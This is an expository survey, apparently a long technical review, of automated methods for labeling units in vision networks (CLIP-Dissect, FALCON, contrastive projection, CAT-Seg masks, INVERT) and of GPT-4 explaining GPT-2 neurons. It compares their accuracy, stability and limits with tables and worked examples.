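Units in a classifier's final layer have a known correct label, because each one stands for a class. Oikarinen and Weng used this to compare the functions on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The concept set was the list of 1,000 class names, and they counted how often the method gave a unit exactly the right one:

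| Function | CIFAR-100 images | Broden images | ImageNet images | ImageNet and Broden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% | 11.4% | 10.4% |
| Rank reorder | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% | 89.9% | 68.4% |
| WPMI | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 61.2% |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 76.8% |

SoftWPMI does best with every probing set. Its lead over rank reorder, the runner-up, is 10 percentage points with CIFAR-100 images and 13 with Broden images, but only 5 to 6 when the probing set includes ImageNet photographs. The 95% is a best case, though. Oikarinen and Weng chose at least the WPMI settings because those settings worked best on the final layer of a ResNet-50, the same units as in this test. Final-layer units are also unusual because training forces each of them, unlike hidden units, to respond to one nameable class.

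The right name also has to be on the list. Oikarinen and Weng used a language model's sentence vectors to measure how similar in meaning the chosen labels were to the class names. The similarity was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common English words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 with the class names themselves. The longer word list helped in this case, but even 20,000 single words produced much less similar labels than the class names did.

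Oikarinen and Weng also tried using pairs of words as labels. A list of 20,000 words has about 200 million pairs, so for each unit they combined only the 100 best single words, which gives 4,950 pairs. They call the first results promising but inconsistent.

Speed is the method's clearest advantage. Oikarinen and Weng timed four methods on the same graphics card as they labeled every unit in five layers of a ResNet-50:

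| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 3 minutes 50 seconds |
| MILAN | 55 minutes 30 seconds |
| Network dissection | More than 4 hours |
| Mu and Andreas's formulas | Well over 14 hours |

Because CLIP-Dissect takes little compute, researchers can use it to study a whole layer at once. Oikarinen and Weng looked at the 2 million weights that connect the 2,048 units of a ResNet-50's last hidden layer to its 1,000 class units, and asked whether large weights connect units with similar labels. For the three largest weights, the hidden unit's label was nearly the same as the class name. Over all the weights, however, the correlation between weight size and label similarity was only 0.12, and among the largest 50,000 it was 0.26. Some classes thus seem to have a hidden unit that already detects them almost completely, but labels explain little about most connections.

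### A cutoff for unclear units

CLIP-Dissect assigns every unit its most similar concept, even if the unit responds to nothing in particular. A low similarity score can indicate such a unit. Oikarinen and Weng had two people judge 500 labels against the ten images that most activated each unit, scoring a match as 1, a partial match as 0.5 and a mismatch as 0. The average was 0.655. The lowest SoftWPMI cutoff at which the remaining labels averaged at least 0.75 was 0.16, and they call units above this cutoff interpretable. By that standard, 69.7% of the units in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 are interpretable, as are 77.8% of those in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

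These percentages depend as much on the cutoff as on the networks, and a target other than 0.75 would have changed them. At λ = 1, a score of 0.16 means that the label is e^0.16, or about 1.17, times as probable for this unit as for the layer's average unit, which is a weak requirement. The labels below the cutoff averaged 0.53, so the "uninterpretable" units include many whose labels people found at least partly right.

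A single cutoff may also suit some layers better than others. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applies CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers, sets a separate threshold for each layer. For one of CLIP's own transformers, the thresholds average 0.17, close to Oikarinen and Weng's value, and vary by about 0.03 between layers.

### Does a label describe the unit or CLIP?

Every CLIP-Dissect label depends on two networks, the one under study and CLIP. Kopf and colleagues regard this as a drawback, because CLIP is itself a black box. If a label is wrong, the user can't easily tell whether the unit behaves oddly or CLIP misjudged the images.

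One experiment shows how much CLIP contributes. Oikarinen and Weng labeled the final layer of the ImageNet ResNet-50 using only photographs from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still gave the correct breed for 46 of the 118 dog-breed units and the correct species for 22 of the 59 bird units. It identified the units for the little blue heron and the great white heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs.

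Network dissection could not label a unit "heron" if no image showed a heron, because the concept's IoU would be zero. A person describing the exemplars would be unlikely to write "heron" either. CLIP-Dissect can choose the label because some pictures may resemble a heron slightly more than others do, even if none shows one. If the unit's activations and CLIP's similarity scores for "heron" are both higher on those pictures, the two sets of scores will match.

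The method's labels have the advantage of naming what the unit is for, not just what happens to be in its exemplar set. The drawback is that readers can't check the labels against the images, so someone who looks at the dolphins can't tell whether "heron" is right. In the final layer, comparing the labels with the class names showed that 39% of the dog labels and 37% of the bird labels were right. Hidden units have no class names, so their labels can't be checked this way.

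In early layers, CLIP-Dissect's labels reflect CLIP's tendencies. Oikarinen and Weng examined units in the first layers of a ResNet-152. CLIP-Dissect named many colors correctly and recognized a unit that responds to printed text, which MILAN missed. But it labeled a unit "underwater" that probably just responds to blue, and another "zebra" that probably responds to stripes. In an early layer of a ResNet-50, it labeled at least four units "snorkeling", including one that MILAN described as "green objects".

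In these errors, the label fits the images that activate the unit, since underwater photographs are blue and zebras have stripes. But it is too specific, because CLIP responds to what the whole photograph shows. SoftWPMI may add to the problem. As the zebra example showed, it penalizes a concept that fits many units of the layer, and in an early layer "blue" and "stripes" are likely to be such concepts. The human annotators who described the "underwater" unit for MILANNOTATIONS made the same mistake.

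The worst failure Oikarinen and Weng report involves a unit that responds to white backgrounds. CLIP-Dissect's label missed the background entirely, presumably because CLIP's image vector mostly reflects the foreground object. CLIP-Dissect labeled another unit "music", although neither people nor MILAN could find a clear concept for it.

The dependence on CLIP also limits which networks the method can describe. Oikarinen and Weng expect it to do poorly on specialized subjects where CLIP's knowledge is limited, such as astronomical images. The modular design helps because users can replace CLIP with any similar model, including one trained for the relevant field.

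The choice of probing images matters too. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much. They drew 100 new probing sets from the original one, each of the same size, by picking images at random and allowing repeats. Then they labeled the units with each set and recorded how often a unit received its most frequent label:

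| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Network dissection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 51.2% | 91.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Base (a newer convolutional network) | 53.7% | 27.8% |

On the transformer, CLIP-Dissect gave a typical unit its most common label in only about half of the runs, and it took almost six different labels to cover 90% of them. Labels also changed when Yan and colleagues varied the size of the probing set from 100 to 50,000 images. One unit's label changed between "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and another's between "python", "reptiles" and "sculpture".

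Some of these changes are harmless, since "slogan" and "signage" may both describe a unit that responds to lettering, but the percentages include every change of word. Yan and colleagues suggest that network dissection is more stable because it uses the location of the activation. The ConvNeXt result does not fit this explanation, since network dissection is by far the less stable method there.

### What averaging throws away

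CLIP-Dissect ignores location because it averages each activation map before making any comparison. In a 14×14 map, which has 196 values, a unit with an activation of 19.6 in one cell and zero elsewhere has an average of 0.1, the same as a unit with 0.1 in every cell. Their entries in q are therefore identical, even though the first unit responds strongly to something small and specific and the second barely responds to the image at all.

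Taking the maximum instead of the average, as Oikarinen and Weng did for the ResNet-152 examples, would separate these two, but it would still not show which part of the picture the unit responded to. Airplanes, runways and sky often appear in the same photographs, so CLIP gives all three words high scores on the exemplars of an airplane unit. The activation map would distinguish the airplane from the sky, since it is high on the airplane and low on the sky. CLIP-Dissect has to rely on other images to tell them apart, such as airplanes indoors or runways without airplanes, and the exemplar set may contain few of them.

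Oikarinen and Weng call this loss of location information the main limitation of their method compared with earlier work, and connect it to the method's trouble with low-level concepts. *WWW* (2024), which presents a later method for explaining what a network detects, where and why, credits CLIP-Dissect with answering only "what". However, *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) points out that a method that ignores location can treat convolutional and fully connected layers in the same way. Units in fully connected layers produce only one number per image, so they have no activation map.

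Information about location can also be added before CLIP sees the images. In *SAND*, Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) mask each image to highlight the regions that matter to the unit, so that the rest of the image is less likely to distort the label. To test the labels, they generated images from each one and measured the share that ranked among the unit's top 0.1% of inputs. According to the supplement, this share averaged 23% for their method and 16% for CLIP-Dissect over four layers of a ResNet-50. The gap was widest in the last of these layers (38% against 23%). It was also clear in the first (24% against 15%), as one would expect if location helps with low-level concepts, but it was too small to mean much in the second.

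### FALCON: removing words that fit the wrong images

Cropping or masking an image cannot separate concepts that occur in the same place. If a unit responds to a shaggy white breed of dog, then "dog", "white" and "shaggy" all fit the same pixels. FALCON, introduced in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023), addresses this by comparing the exemplars with similar images that do not activate the unit. A word that also fits those images cannot explain what distinguishes the exemplars.

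FALCON first crops each exemplar to the region that matters for the unit, which it finds with GradCAM, a method that uses gradients to make a heat map of the image. For each crop, it retrieves the five captions whose CLIP vectors are closest to the crop's from LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the internet. It splits these captions into nouns, verbs, adjectives and short noun phrases, and drops uninformative words such as "photo" and "background".

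FALCON scores each remaining word by taking, for every crop, the highest CLIP similarity among the retrieved captions that contain the word, or zero if none does, and averaging these values over the crops. In an invented example with three crops, "dog" appears in captions for all three, with highest similarities of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.28, so it scores 0.30. "Komondor", the dog's breed, appears in captions for only two, with highest similarities of 0.33 and 0.30, so it scores 0.21. FALCON keeps words that score at least 0.08.

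FALCON uses the network itself to find contrasting images, on which the unit's activation is below its average while all the other units in the layer respond much as they do to the exemplars. These images therefore resemble the exemplars in every respect the layer can represent, except the one that this unit adds. FALCON finds captions for them in the same way, but without cropping, and deletes the words in those captions from the unit's list.

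One unit of SimCLR, a network trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels, responds to komondors. Its highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30), followed by "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded", with scores from 0.29 down to 0.16. The contrasting images showed other white dogs, so FALCON removed "white" and "dog" and kept the other four words. A method that reports only the highest-scoring word would have labeled the unit "white". For another unit, which responds to emergency vehicles seen from the side, the contrasting images showed ordinary vans, and the remaining words included "ambulance" and "side".

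SoftWPMI corrects for words that fit many other units in the layer, while FALCON corrects for words that fit images this unit doesn't respond to. FALCON's correction more directly addresses what the unit responds to. But FALCON returns a set of words rather than a phrase, so the reader has to work out that "coat", "corded" and "shaggy" describe a dog's fur.

Kalibhat and colleagues showed crowd workers the exemplars of 115 units next to the contrasting images, and asked which label described the exemplars but not the contrasting images. The workers chose FALCON's words 86% of the time, MILAN's description 13% and network dissection's label 0.1%. However, FALCON was designed to answer this question, and neither of the other methods used the contrasting images. In a separate comparison over 91 units, workers preferred words from the retrieved captions to words from captions generated by BLIP-2,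 a captioning model, by 58% to 42%.

FALCON labels far fewer units than CLIP-Dissect. It labels a unit only if more than ten images activate it at least 16 standard deviations above the mean of the layer's values. Among seven versions of ResNet-50, the share of final-layer units that met this condition ranged from 0.7% in the one trained on labeled images to 26% in one trained without labels. These figures are compatible with the 70 to 78% that Oikarinen and Weng report, because FALCON selects units by how strongly they respond, before considering any words, whereas CLIP-Dissect's cutoff is based on how well a word fits.

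Some units that met the condition still had exemplars with nothing obvious in common. Kalibhat and colleagues found that pairs of such units were often easier to describe. In a network trained with the DINO method, unit 763 responded to both red-capped mushrooms and underwater corals, and unit 1927 to both rockets and morels. The images that strongly activated both units showed only morels and similar textures. Using such groups, FALCON can describe more of what the layer represents, but the descriptions apply only to the groups, and the individual polysemantic units remain unlabeled.

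Kopf and colleagues later compared labeling methods, including FALCON and CLIP-Dissect, on randomly chosen units of a ResNet-18. They generated images from each label and checked whether the unit responded to them more strongly than to other photographs. FALCON's labels did about as well as chance, while CLIP-Dissect's did well in most layers. FALCON may have done poorly partly because the units were chosen at random. It normally labels only units that meet its condition, and fewer than 1% did in a ResNet-50 that, like the ResNet-18, had learned from labeled images. Most of the random units were therefore probably ones that FALCON would leave out.

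### Subtracting vectors instead of words

Deleting words can remove useful information. A komondor is a dog, so the word FALCON removed would have helped a reader who doesn't know the breed. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, object that a word can be partly relevant, which a method that either keeps or deletes it can't account for. They instead make the correction in CLIP's vector space, where it can vary by degree.

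Their method pairs each exemplar with the most similar image, according to CLIP, that activates the unit less than average. It then subtracts from the exemplar's vector the part that points in the direction of its partner:

v = x⁺ − γ (x⁺ · x⁻) x⁻

Here x⁺ and x⁻ are the unit-length CLIP vectors of the exemplar and its partner, and γ, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the subtraction. The method adds up the results for all pairs, giving more weight to exemplars with higher activation, and picks the concept whose text vector is most similar to the total.

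Nearly all the images that activated one unit most strongly showed a spider in its web. Methods that used only exemplars produced the label "spider" or "garden spider". The partner images contained spiders and insects but no webs, so the subtraction removed the spider and left "spider web". Pictures of webs did activate the unit strongly, and one of its top five images showed a web with no spider.

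Bouanani and colleagues tested the labels by generating images from them and measuring the unit's average response as a share of its highest response to real photographs. When both methods chose from the same list of names, labels from the new method reached 34.4% on a ResNet-50, compared with 31.1% for CLIP-Dissect. On a ResNet-101 the figures were 37.1% and 36.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

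The subtraction can also remove features that the unit responds to. One unit responded to elephants, and its partner images showed other animals in the same landscape. The method subtracted so much of the animal content that the best match was "elephant tree", a plant. At γ = 0.5 it chose "African elephant". The method assumes that an exemplar and its partner share only what is irrelevant to the unit. If a unit responds specifically to cats in cartons, and the partners show cats without cartons, the subtraction leaves "carton".

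This risk grows when all the images look alike. On photographs of skin lesions, exemplars and partners had an average CLIP similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector only 0.28 times as long as the original, and much of what remains may be noise. When the method chose labels from eight diagnoses, the labels' scores from a dermatology version of CLIP had a correlation of 0.12 with the units' activations, compared with 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect. The correlation rose to 0.25 with γ = 0.5 and a longer list of candidate labels, written by a language model given both sets of images. CLIP-Dissect reached 0.23 with the same list, but with only 64 units in the test, that difference is too small to show which method is better.

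## Labels matched to regions with open-vocabulary segmentation

CLIP-Dissect dropped both network dissection's concept list and its overlap test. La Rosa and Gilpin dropped the list but still judge a label by overlap, using masks from a model that can segment the regions matching any phrase a user types in.

The best argument for measuring overlap is that masks easily separate an object from its usual surroundings, which CLIP-Dissect has trouble doing. In a hypothetical photograph of 100 pixels, an airplane covers 8 pixels and the sky covers 70. An airplane unit is active on 6 pixels, of which 5 are airplane and 1 is sky. The IoU is 5/9, or 0.56, for "airplane" and 1/75, or 0.01, for "sky".

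The argument is stronger for parts of objects. Nearly every photograph of a bird shows a head, a wing and a breast, so knowing which photographs contain a wing hardly helps to distinguish a wing unit from a head unit.

### Masks for any phrase

An open-vocabulary segmentation model takes an image and a list of phrases and assigns each pixel to one of the phrases, whereas an ordinary segmentation model uses only the classes it learned in training. *CAT-Seg* (Cho, Shin and colleagues, 2023) builds such a model from CLIP, and La Rosa and Gilpin use it for their main results.

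Cho and colleagues changed CLIP's last attention layer so that it keeps a separate vector for each position in a 24×24 grid, instead of one for the whole image. The cosine similarity between these vectors and a phrase's text vector gives a rough map of where the phrase fits. Some further layers clean up the map for each phrase separately, suppressing stray matches in the background. Others compare the phrases at each position, so that a chair doesn't also count as a sofa. A decoder then enlarges the maps, and each pixel gets the phrase with the highest score.

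Human outlines are still necessary, but only for training. CAT-Seg learned from 118,000 images in which people had marked 171 categories, but it can also segment objects outside those categories. For example, it correctly segmented a birdcage, which was not in the training categories. A variant that processed CLIP's vectors instead of the similarities labeled it a bucket, one of the training categories.

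Its masks still contain many errors. On ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs with objects outlined by people, the larger version of CAT-Seg reaches a mean IoU of 37.9% when choosing from 150 categories and 16.0% when choosing from 847. On a dataset of 200 bird species it reaches 22.9%, compared with 84.6% for the best model trained on that dataset's outlines.

### From masks to a formula

In La Rosa and Gilpin's method, the user first divides a set of concepts into subsets by level of detail, such as one for species and another for body parts. The segmentation model runs once per subset and gives each pixel one phrase from it. If "animal" and "cat" were in the same subset, each pixel of a cat could get only one of the two labels, though both are correct. Separate subsets allow the pixel to have both. They also make AND useful in formulas, because two phrases from the same subset never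 share a pixel.

Next, La Rosa and Gilpin split all the unit's activations into five ranges using k-means, an algorithm that groups similar values, and look for a separate label for each range. Network dissection keeps only the top 0.5% or 1% of activations. Range 5 holds the strongest activations, and the lower ranges can show what else the unit responds to.

For each range, the unit's mask now consists of the pixels where its activation falls within that range. The method searches for the formula that has the highest IoU with this mask over the whole probing set. A formula joins up to three concepts with AND, OR or AND NOT. The method uses beam search, as Mu and Andreas did, and keeps the five best formulas at each length.

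Counting pixels for every candidate would be slow, so the search first estimates each IoU from the rectangles that enclose the masks and the rectangles that fit inside them. The estimate assumes the largest intersection and the smallest label mask that these rectangles allow, so it is never lower than the true IoU. The search therefore skips any candidate whose estimate is below the lowest IoU in the beam.

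Finally, the user may revise the concept set. For one unit in a scene classifier, the formula contained "trade name, brand name" and had an IoU of 0.093. The photographs suggested that the unit responded to shops or shop windows, which were not in the concept set. After La Rosa and Gilpin added these concepts and generated new masks, the formula included them and its IoU rose. They argue that such revisions keep the labels faithful, because the search won't select a phrase that matches the activations badly. This protects against bad suggestions, but the user chooses the phrase after looking at the unit's images, and the new IoU comes from the same probing set, so a small rise is weak evidence that the new label is better.

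The subsets also let a user examine one level of detail at a time. For a unit in a bird classifier, one formula contained species and colored birds, and another contained parts of birds. The formula that could use concepts from all the subsets had the highest IoU, but it was limited to three concepts, so it omitted some of these.

### Model masks compared with human outlines

La Rosa and Gilpin first tested whether labels get worse when a model supplies the masks. They labeled 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using ADE20K's validation photographs as the probing set. The same formula search ran with three sources of masks: ADE20K's human outlines, a closed segmentation model that knows only the categories of its training data, and CAT-Seg with ADE20K's category names as its list. The closed model is a newer version of what Bau and colleagues used in 2020. The average IoU was:

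| Activation range | Human outlines | Closed model | CAT-Seg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 |

The CAT-Seg figure for range 3 comes from the paper's appendix. The main table prints 0.130 there, which repeats the row for range 2.

La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that using model masks causes no significant loss of quality. The scores support a narrower conclusion, because each column measures overlap with its own masks. If CAT-Seg mistakes some cabinets for refrigerators and the unit responds to both, "refrigerator" gets a higher IoU than it would with accurate outlines. CAT-Seg's higher score in range 5 (0.079 versus 0.070) therefore does not show that it led to better labels than human outlines did. The two versions share only 56% of their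 labels in that range.

The scores also can't be compared between ranges, because they are highest in range 1, where the labels are least informative. Activations there often match no particular concept, and the search then returns a default label, which is "building" with human outlines and "person" with CAT-Seg.

Smaller tests, with 50 units each, show how much the scores depend on the list of categories. With an extended ADE20K list of 847 categories, CAT-Seg's average IoU in range 5 was 0.103, compared with 0.098 for human outlines and 0.071 for the closed model. With photographs and category names from Pascal VOC, which has only 20 object classes, CAT-Seg scored 0.051, compared with 0.077 for human outlines and 0.084 for the closed model. Four other open-vocabulary models scored between 0.051 and 0.058 on Pascal VOC. The open-vocabulary models probably scored low because they must give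 every pixel a phrase from the list, and most things in a photograph are not among the 20 objects. The closed model used its own, longer list.

### Bird species

La Rosa and Gilpin designed their method mainly for datasets without outlines. To imitate this case, they used CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and set aside its separately published outlines. They labeled the 2,048 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained to recognize the bird species.

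The concept set came from the categories in CUB's annotations: species ("black footed albatross"), colors, shapes ("long-legged bird"), parts ("bird's wing"), colored parts ("blue bird's wing"), and the shapes and patterns of parts. La Rosa and Gilpin added ADE20K's categories to cover backgrounds such as water, and revised the list several times after looking at the results. The wording of the concepts affected the masks. For instance, writing "bird's" before the name of a part improved them. The method therefore relied on a detailed list that specialists had largely prepared, though it didn't need outlines of these birds.

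The search with human outlines had to use ADE20K's photographs, since it had no masks for the birds. The average IoU was:

| Activation range | Human outlines, ADE20K photographs | Closed model, bird photographs | CAT-Seg, bird photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.248 | 0.388 | 0.357 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.170 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.091 | 0.113 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.052 | 0.029 | 0.077 |

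Probing a bird classifier with ADE20K's photographs of rooms and streets produced misleading labels. One of the best matches in range 5 was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. The label may correctly describe which parts of the photographs activate the unit, but it does not explain how the unit helps to recognize a species.

The closed model failed differently, because its labels were too broad. In range 5, they covered 67% of the pixels where the unit was active, but the unit was active on only 3% of the pixels they covered. This can happen when a unit responds to a patch of color on a bird's head and is labeled "bird". The IoU is low because the labeled region is much larger than the active one. Overlap therefore penalizes vague labels without a separate correction such as MILAN's subtraction of log p(d).

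CAT-Seg's labels were more balanced but still matched the unit's activation loosely. They covered 19% of the active pixels in range 5, the unit's strongest activation, and the unit was active on 13% of the pixels they covered.

### How people rated the labels

La Rosa and Gilpin also recruited 100 people with experience of AI evaluation tasks and excluded three who finished suspiciously fast. Participants saw a formula next to images with the active regions of range 5 highlighted. They rated, from 1 (none) to 5 (all), how many of the formula's concepts met a criterion. A concept was aligned if it appeared in at least some of the regions, precise if it had the right level of detail, and relevant if it helped distinguish the network's classes.

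| Network and source of masks | Aligned | Precise | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365, human outlines | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Places365, closed model | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Places365, CAT-Seg | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| CUB, human outlines (ADE20K photographs) | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| CUB, closed model | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| CUB, CAT-Seg | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

On CUB, people found the closed model's labels better aligned than CAT-Seg's, and almost as precise. La Rosa and Gilpin explain that the closed model's labels were often just the word "bird", which non-experts hesitate to mark down even when the highlighted regions show only wings or heads. A one-word label also leaves participants to choose between "none" and "all", and they tended to choose "all". For alignment, though, the high rating is correct, because the regions do show birds and the criterion doesn't penalize vague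 labels.

CAT-Seg's clearest advantage is its relevance score of 4.30, but that score mostly reflects the choice of concept set rather than what the units respond to. A species name helps to distinguish species whether or not the unit responds to that species, so participants could give a high rating from the label alone.

La Rosa and Gilpin divided 60 units per network among three methods and three criteria, so each average covers only about seven units. No two methods labeled the same unit, so some of the differences between methods may come from the units themselves.

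### Where the masks fail

A wrong mask can produce a wrong label even if the search works perfectly. In ADE20K, CAT-Seg often labeled vertical tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin consider such errors easy to spot by looking at the images, but that requires someone to check every unit.

If an object is missing from a subset, the model assigns its pixels to one of the listed phrases, which distorts that phrase's IoU for every unit. Adding "background" and "other" to each subset gives the model labels for these pixels, but how well this works depends on whether its training included such a class. Each added phrase can also change the masks of the phrases already there.

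Open-vocabulary segmentation models are particularly weak on patterns and textures. Most learn from phrases in a fixed template, such as "a photo of a ...", which suits "tree" but not "striped". La Rosa and Gilpin tried other templates and got worse masks and labels. For some units whose images shared an obvious pattern, neither human outlines nor CAT-Seg led to a good label, because the pattern was not in the concept set. La Rosa and Gilpin tested only last convolutional layers, where units that respond to objects and parts are common. The weakness would probably matter more in early layers, where units respond mainly to colors and textures.

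The masks may be useless in specialized fields. Cho and colleagues tested CAT-Seg on four medical datasets, where the larger version had an average IoU of 24.7%, below the 29.5% expected from random guessing. They suspect that CLIP has learned too little about such images.

The method is also slow. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that labeling the bird classifier's units takes about eight days on one workstation. CLIP-Dissect takes minutes for a network of this size, though the timings come from different hardware. Memory limits the number of phrases, because a segmentation model stores a separate map for each one, and La Rosa and Gilpin say that testing the 10,000 most common English words is infeasible.

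SAND, the image-masking method of Srinivas and colleagues, uses location without having to find every concept in every photograph, but it doesn't use overlap to choose the label.

### Formulas without masks

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which keeps logical formulas but replaces masks with a list of the concepts in each image. INVERT reduces a unit's activation map to one number per image, usually the average, and scores a concept by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. For example, if two airplane photographs have activations of 3.1 and 0.9, and three other photographs have 1.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the airplane photograph has the higher activation in five of the six possible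 pairs. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A beam search then looks for the formula with the highest AUC. Without a constraint, it favors narrow concepts, so the user can require that a formula cover a minimum share of the images. For one ResNet-18 unit, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96 and covered 0.3% of the images. With a minimum of 1%, the search returned a formula about public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, with an AUC of 0.82.

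INVERT also reports a p-value for each label, because AUC is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney test statistic. This addresses the worry that a low IoU might be due to chance. However, the search picks the best of many formulas and then tests it on the same images, so a small p-value is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

On output units, whose correct labels are known, INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of units in three ImageNet classifiers, while network dissection found it for about 19%. That comparison is uneven because these units produce one number per image, so network dissection has no activation map to use. The comparison is fairer on two segmentation networks, whose output units do have maps. INVERT was right for 98.8% and 95.2% of those units, and network dissection for 95.1% and 95.2%. Masks therefore gave no advantage on these units, although each had learned a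 single named class.

INVERT still depends on labeled images, as Bykov and colleagues acknowledge. It labeled one unit "African chameleon" until they added 50 photographs with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, after which it labeled the unit "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. This concept was easy to add because a program could print the watermarks, but for most concepts someone would have to find and label the photographs.

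AUC also failed a test that IoU passed. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared 18 ways of scoring labels and checked whether each score falls when a concept's annotations are incomplete or include too much. If half of the truck photographs lost the label "truck", the other half would still activate a truck unit more than nearly all other images, so AUC would barely change.

Like CLIP-Dissect, INVERT ignores location, so it would struggle to tell apart the parts of birds in CUB.

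## Language models that explain neurons, and what they took from the vision methods

An explanation of a unit can serve as a hypothesis about when the unit will be active. The explanation is then correct if it predicts the unit's activations on inputs that were not used to write it. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI built a method around this test in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They worked with text instead of images, using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model.

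### Explain, simulate, score

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each neuron produces one activation per token, so its activations show where in a passage it responds, much as an activation map shows where in a photograph a vision unit responds.

According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, picked the five with the highest activations. The team gave GPT-4 these excerpts as a list of tokens with their activations, along with a few worked examples, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of the neuron.

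A second GPT-4, the simulator, then received the explanation and some new excerpts without their activations. It predicted how active the neuron would be on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s over all tokens t:

score = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)²]

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. The score is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and near 0 if they are unrelated. In this invented example, a neuron responds to the names of cities:

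| | The | train | from | Paris | reaches | Lyon | in | France | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | |
| Simulated from "names of cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Simulated from "names of places" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.74 |

The vaguer explanation scores lower because it wrongly predicts activity on "France". If the sentence had ended at "Lyon", the two would have tied.

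A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the simulated activations could replace the real ones without changing the model's predictions. Bills and colleagues therefore also made this replacement in GPT-2 XL and measured how much its predictions changed, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*. This ablation score is 1 if the predictions don't change, and 0 if they change as much as they would if the neuron were fixed at its average activation. Computing it takes a lot of computation, so the team mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also confirmed that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, since a simulator might pick up on wording that means nothing to a human reader.

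### Most neurons score poorly

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of these neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that most of those high-scoring neurons are not very interesting and the vast majority of explanations score poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the mean score as 0.151. In most layers, the most common scores were close to zero.

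People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. Scores rose slowly with the capability of the explainer and fell sharply for neurons in larger models. GPT-4 could also improve an explanation by thinking of possible counterexamples and revising the text after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

Even the better scores partly reflected luck. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 explain a sample of neurons again with the original prompt, and used a GPT-3.5 model as the simulator. Random neurons averaged 0.12, while neurons that had scored above 0.35 the first time averaged 0.23. The weaker simulator probably explains some of this drop, but selecting neurons by a noisy score also picks some whose first score was too high.

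A low score can mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern or that the neuron has no simple pattern. To separate the two, Bills and colleagues looked for directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain and simulate it, adjusted the weights to match the simulation better, and repeated. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Part of that gain comes from adjusting the direction to fit the explanation, which isn't possible with a neuron. Still, the result suggests that GPT-4 could explain much of what the layer represents if it were given better units.

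### Which parts the vision methods already had

The closest forerunner is MILAN, the captioning method of Hernandez and colleagues:

| Part | Vision methods | Bills and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | MILAN: the 15 strongest images, with active regions highlighted | The 5 strongest excerpts, with the activation of every token |
| Label | MILAN: a free-text phrase | A free-text phrase or sentence |
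| Describer | MILAN: a captioning model trained on 60,000 human descriptions | GPT-4, with instructions and a few examples |
| Handling of vague labels | MILAN and CLIP-Dissect: subtract how common the label is in general | Vague explanations lose points if they predict activity where there is none |
| Test on new inputs | None when labeling a unit | Simulated activations compared with real ones |

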